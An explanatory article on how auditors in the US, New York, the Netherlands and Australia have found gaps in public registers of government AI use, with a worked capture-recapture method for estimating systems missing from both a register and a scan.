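Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 inventories contained gaps or inaccuracies. It found these problems by comparing the entries with the official instructions and asking agencies about the differences. Many entries lacked required details, such as whether the system was already in use. Agencies had also listed 277 research projects that did not belong there, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

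All of these are faults in existing entries, and some made the inventories too long. They do not show how many systems were missing.

The Small Business Administration was one of three other agencies that told GAO they had no AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small business programmes, said that the agency had a number of AI uses before 2025, at various stages of adoption, but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that agency officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had nothing to report, and they may have been right at first. Officials could not tell GAO why no inventory had appeared, because the agency had kept poor records and the staff responsible had changed.

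GAO came closest to a full completeness test at the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report with the same main title, counted 126 active AI uses in the agency's inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Checking the entries themselves, GAO found 62 with at least one fault. It then identified missing systems from other evidence:

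- An earlier GAO audit of identity checks had found that a contractor, ID.me, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known this.
- The criminal investigation unit used several AI tools from contractors to gather online information for its cases. Its officials said the rules had been unclear about commercial tools, and they planned to add seven uses to the inventory.

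GAO did not set out to count every missing use, and there may be many more. About 80% of the listed uses involved a contractor, but nobody had searched the IRS's thousands of existing contract documents for AI. Procurement officials warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants and not the technology, but an official who had tried keyword searches thought they would work. The IRS already had software, listed in the inventory as an AI system, that could search the full text of its contracts. It agreed to GAO's recommendation to identify all existing contracts that involve AI.

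Demanding accurate entries can make a register less complete. If an auditor criticises poor entries but not omissions, managers may decide that leaving a system out is safer than describing it badly. After losing most of its staff, the IRS team that ran the inventory accepted entries with little more than a name and a contact, because it preferred a partial entry to none. This was a sensible way to make the inventory more complete, although it produced some of the faults that GAO counted.

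The number of entries is also an unreliable measure of growth. Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025) reports that listed uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year. GAO took these figures from the agencies' own inventories, and it had chosen agencies that already reported using generative AI. If the inventories contained 60% of all uses in 2023 and 90% in 2024, actual use would have risen by only 30%, from about 950 to 1,230. The rest of the listed increase would come from more complete reporting.

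### New York's public agencies

The State Comptroller has also audited the AI that New York's own agencies use. In the 2023 city audit, the auditors compared the tools agencies had reported internally with those the city had published. City & State (2023) reported that agencies had declared 23 tools in 2020, but only 16 appeared in the public report. The auditors also examined a few agencies directly and found that the education department had not reported Teach to One 360, an AI tool it used for planning lessons.

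The buildings department told the auditors that it did not use AI. But according to The Forum, a local newspaper, it let the inspectors who check the façades of tall buildings use AI to spot defects, and did not require them to report this. The department's answer may have been literally true, because its own staff were not using the tools. An auditor who asks "Do you use AI?" should also ask whether anyone supplies the organisation with work that AI helped to produce.

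A 2025 audit of state agencies found a different kind of omission. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State Agencies* reports that the motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from its AI policy, although the state's guidelines clearly defined such systems as AI. By using a narrower definition of AI, the department kept the system out of review without having to hide it.

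The Comptroller published another audit of the city in August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. The city's technology office said its March report had documented a record number of tools, though better reporting could explain the increase. Smart Cities Dive added that the city still had no agreed definition of AI, so two agencies can honestly give different answers to the same question.

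### A Dutch questionnaire and an Australian "no AI" statement

The Netherlands Court of Audit sent a questionnaire to 70 government organisations and compared the replies with the country's public Algorithm Register. The organisations declared 433 AI systems, and only 5% were in the register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). The full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), gives the number of registered systems as 22.

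Organisations did not necessarily break a rule by leaving 411 of the 433 systems unregistered. Only 120 systems were in use, and most of the others were experiments or abandoned systems. National policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to register systems with a significant impact, and did not require them to register others. The organisations rated only 30 systems as high-risk, but the court noted that they had an incentive to choose lower ratings to avoid stricter rules.

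The figure of 433 is itself probably too low. The court did not check whether the answers were complete, and it excluded military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants used on their own initiative. A few organisations were not sure whether they were using systems that EU law was about to ban. A questionnaire is good at finding unregistered systems that managers know about, but it tends to miss those they do not.

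The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) told parliament in a letter that the register contained 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, up from 675 in January. That figure includes algorithms that are not AI and entries from local governments, so it cannot be compared with the 433. The ministry decided against a legal duty to register for now, and asked the central government's internal auditors to test whether the register was complete.

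Old versions of a public statement can also be useful evidence. Australia's NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission, which regulates disability services, said on its website that it did not use AI. APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*, which saves successive versions of the statement, shows that the commission replaced it in February 2026. The new version disclosed Microsoft's Copilot Chat and a contact centre that used AI to transcribe calls and assess callers' mood. It also said that an AI model would start labelling complaints and incident reports that month.

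The change does not prove that the earlier statement was false, because the commission could have introduced the tools and updated its website at about the same time. But a project to label complaints needs preparation, so some AI work was probably under way while the commission still said "no AI" on its website. Contracts, licence records and the first entries in the system's logs would show when the commission began using each tool.

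In December 2026, the commission rewrote the statement again. It named two more AI tools and confirmed that the labelling had begun, but dropped an earlier promise not to automate recruitment decisions. This gives an auditor a good reason to ask about recruitment, but it is not evidence that the commission has broken the promise. An AI model writes the tracker's summaries of changes, so an auditor should read the saved statements before relying on the summaries.

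### Estimating what two lists both miss

None of these audits appears to have used a technical scan, in which software searches an organisation's computers and network traffic for AI tools. A scan would provide a second list of AI systems to compare with the register. If the two lists are independent, auditors can use their overlap to estimate how many systems are on neither.

Suppose an organisation's register contains 40 AI systems and a scan finds 30, of which 15 are in the register. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different systems. The register includes 15 of the 30 systems that the scan found, or half. If it also includes half of all the systems in the organisation, the total must be twice 40, or 80. In general, if the lists contain a and b systems and have m in common, the estimated total is:

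N = a × b / m = 40 × 30 / 15 = 80

An estimated 25 systems are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 15 systems. A standard correction for small numbers lowers it to about 78, with a 95% interval from roughly 58 to 99. The auditor can be fairly confident that the register is missing many systems, but not that it is missing exactly 40.

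Errors in either list can change the result. Suppose 5 of the 15 shared systems have different names in the register and the scan, and the auditor fails to match them. The overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 120. If instead 5 of the systems that only the scan found are not AI, the correct estimate is 40 × 25 / 15, or about 67. Both problems are realistic. The State Department had to remove entries that were not AI, and the IRS and GAO disagreed about whether one model used by several departments should have one entry or several. The auditor should decide what counts as one system before comparing the lists.

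### When both lists miss the same systems

The calculation assumes that a system in the register is no more likely than any other to appear in the scan. But large systems bought centrally are easy to register and to detect in a scan, while both lists will miss a free chatbot on a caseworker's phone. If the organisation in the example also has 60 uses of AI that neither list could include, the formula still gives 80, although the true total is 140.

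The estimate can also be too low simply because some systems are more likely than others to appear on both lists. Suppose each list includes 60% of 50 centrally bought systems and 10% of 50 small web tools. Each list will contain about 35 systems, with 18 or 19 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of about 66, a third below the true 100. Estimating the two kinds of system separately would correct this in principle, but the lists would share at most one small tool, which is far too few for a useful estimate.

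The most extreme case is New York City in 2020. The city drew its 16 published tools from an internal list of 23 that agencies had reported, so all 16 were on both lists, and the published list provided no new evidence about what the internal one was missing. The formula gives 23 × 16 / 16 = 23, which would mean the internal list was complete, but the auditors found a tool, Teach to One 360, that was on neither list.

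The Dutch questionnaire and register are not fully independent, because the same organisations supplied both. This can make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If an auditor instead asks staff only about tools that they think are unregistered, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

An auditor can test the estimate against a third source. In the first example, the 55 known systems make up about 69% of the estimated 80. If the auditor then finds 24 AI systems through invoices and interviews, 16 or 17 of them should already be on at least one of the two lists if the estimate is right. If only 8 are, the lists cover about a third of the systems that invoices and interviews can find, and the total may be nearer 165 than 80.

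For the benefits office, the auditor could combine a network scan with a search of invoices and contracts, and ask each supplier in writing which AI features its software contains and when it switched them on. Interviews with a random sample of caseworkers would cover tools on personal phones, if the caseworkers answer honestly. The auditor should draw up these lists before looking at the register, so that its entries do not influence the search. The audit report should give the number of systems found separately from the estimated total, and name the kinds of AI use that none of the sources could have detected.
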